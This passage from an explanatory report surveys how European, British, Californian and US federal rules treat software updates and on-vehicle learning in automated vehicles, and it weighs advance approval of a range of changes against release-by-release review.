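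The definitions do not distinguish parameters the manufacturer installs from parameters the car learns by itself. Oversight of driver assistance seems to be closer in practice. TechCentral.ie reports that a European authority tests every Tesla software update before release and can refuse it. That goes further than Regulation No. 156, which leaves the first judgement to the manufacturer.

#### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

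The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. For each vehicle, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for making sure it can still do so. This duty applies whatever caused the driving to change, so it would cover changes from learning on the vehicle, though the Act has no special procedure for them.

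A Statement of Safety Principles, which is still a draft, will define "safely". The draft requires safety equivalent to "a careful and competent human driver", according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* by techUK, a trade association that supports the draft. The draft's ten principles describe observable behaviour and set no numerical targets. A company could use a 3-second TTC limit to show that its car drives carefully, but the company would have to justify the number itself.

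Parliament has to approve the final statement before it takes effect. The government expects to consult on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year. Companies should learn from that consultation which updates will need notice or a new authorisation.

#### California's regulations

California has the most specific list. The state approved new rules on 28 April 2026, as Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reported. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer needs approval before it makes a change that would:

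- move the vehicle to a different level of automation or add one
- let it use a new type of road
- raise its maximum speed by more than 15 mph above the permit
- let it drive in a new area
- remove a restriction, such as one on fog or wet roads
- add another make or model
- alter its days or hours of operation

The application must include an updated safety case. Most light vehicles also need at least 25,000 further test miles, and heavy trucks need at least 250,000. By the zero-failure formula, 25,000 miles without a particular kind of violation would show, at best, that it occurs less than about once in 8,300 miles, so the applicant has to rely mostly on the safety case to argue that the updated policy is safe.

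Every item on the list concerns where, when or in what the software drives. The list doesn't include a change to the policy alone, whether engineers retrained it or the car learned it. Waymo's August 2025 release, which changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, doesn't appear to match any item, so these rules, which came later, would probably have allowed the release without prior approval.

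The speed threshold is also generous. A vehicle with a permit for 50 mph could go to 65 mph without an amendment under that item. At a braking rate of 6 m/s², its stopping distance would rise from about 42 to 70 metres, not counting reaction time. The rule compares the new speed with the permit instead of with the last software version, which is good because it prevents a company from raising the speed indefinitely in small steps.

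The department can also immediately suspend a permit if a manufacturer deploys functions it didn't disclose, or suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open recall. Manufacturers must also provide updates when traffic law changes. Privately owned vehicles may not drive themselves until they have installed the updates that the manufacturer has validated and released. An owner who distrusts a new version therefore can't keep using the old one for self-driving, which makes the manufacturer's gate more important.

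The rules may not last in their current form. Inside Global Tech reported that the California Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, had vowed legal action and that leading politicians had promised to overturn the rules.

#### Federal rules in the United States

Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they have to report and remedy safety defects that appear later. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles or updates in advance. Neither an update to a driving policy nor learning on the vehicle needs federal approval, unless the change puts the vehicle out of compliance with a standard.

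Performance standards for automated driving itself are still at an early stage. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed changes to its brake standard for automated vehicles. According to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed national programme for automated vehicles, on the same day. NHTSA (2026) also asked for comments on the draft global regulation and how it might relate to future US action.

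In July NHTSA began work on new voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include safety cases, continuous monitoring and "post-deployment enhancement". The last of these would be the natural place for advice on updates. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Such guidance might influence careful companies, but it wouldn't give the agency the power to block a release in advance.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

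An authority could approve a range of future changes along with the original policy. The US Food and Drug Administration can already do this for AI-enabled medical devices, by authorising a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they could have. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

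A plan for the car-following policy might allow time gaps from 1.8 to 2 seconds and braking from 4 to 6 m/s², on dry motorways at up to 30 m/s. The guard, sensors and computer would have to stay the same. Every candidate would still go through the gate, and the company would compare it with the originally approved version as well as the incumbent. The plan would also list the results that would suspend it, such as twice as many interventions by the guard.

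The best reason for such a plan is speed. When Tesla's October 2021 release caused false braking, the company began sending out a fix within about two days. California allows itself 30 business days to tell an applicant whether an application is incomplete. That deadline doesn't apply to software fixes, but reviewing every release on a similar schedule would leave known faults on the road or keep whole fleets parked. It might also lead companies to combine changes into a few large releases, which are harder to test and diagnose than small ones.

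A plan also requires the company to commit to its limits before it knows which candidate it will want to release, so it is less tempted to explain away an unfavorable test result.

One argument for reviewing each release is that a plan written in advance can't foresee how every update will interact with the existing software. Waymo's change to its predictions was dangerous because of an older rule elsewhere in the software, and a plan might well have listed better prediction as a routine improvement. The company that wants to release an update also has a conflict of interest when it decides whether the update falls within the plan. An independent reviewer has less reason to call a borderline change minor.

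It is less clear that reviewers would find the faults. Waymo's engineers knew the system far better than any authority could, and their pre-release tests still missed the problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* describes a proposal for a UN working group on AI, according to which approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI. A reviewer in that position may end up only checking that the paperwork is complete. Testing each candidate on an independent set of secret scenarios would probably achieve more, and a computer can do that in hours.

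Advance approval works best for a simple controller, where a parameter such as the time gap has a clear meaning and someone can prove its whole range safe. A large neural network has no such parameters, so a plan for one would have to limit its behaviour, and each version would still need testing against those limits. Changes to the guard, the sensors or the operational design domain undermine the plan's assumptions, so it makes sense for an authority to review them individually.

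Learning on the vehicle is the hardest case for release-by-release review. If 3,000 cars each adjust their own policy every night, no authority could examine 3,000 new versions a day. One option is to let the cars learn only within a certified parameter region, with an onboard check that blocks any change outside it. The other is to have the cars collect data without changing their own policies. The manufacturer would then use the combined data to produce a single candidate policy and put it through the safety gate.
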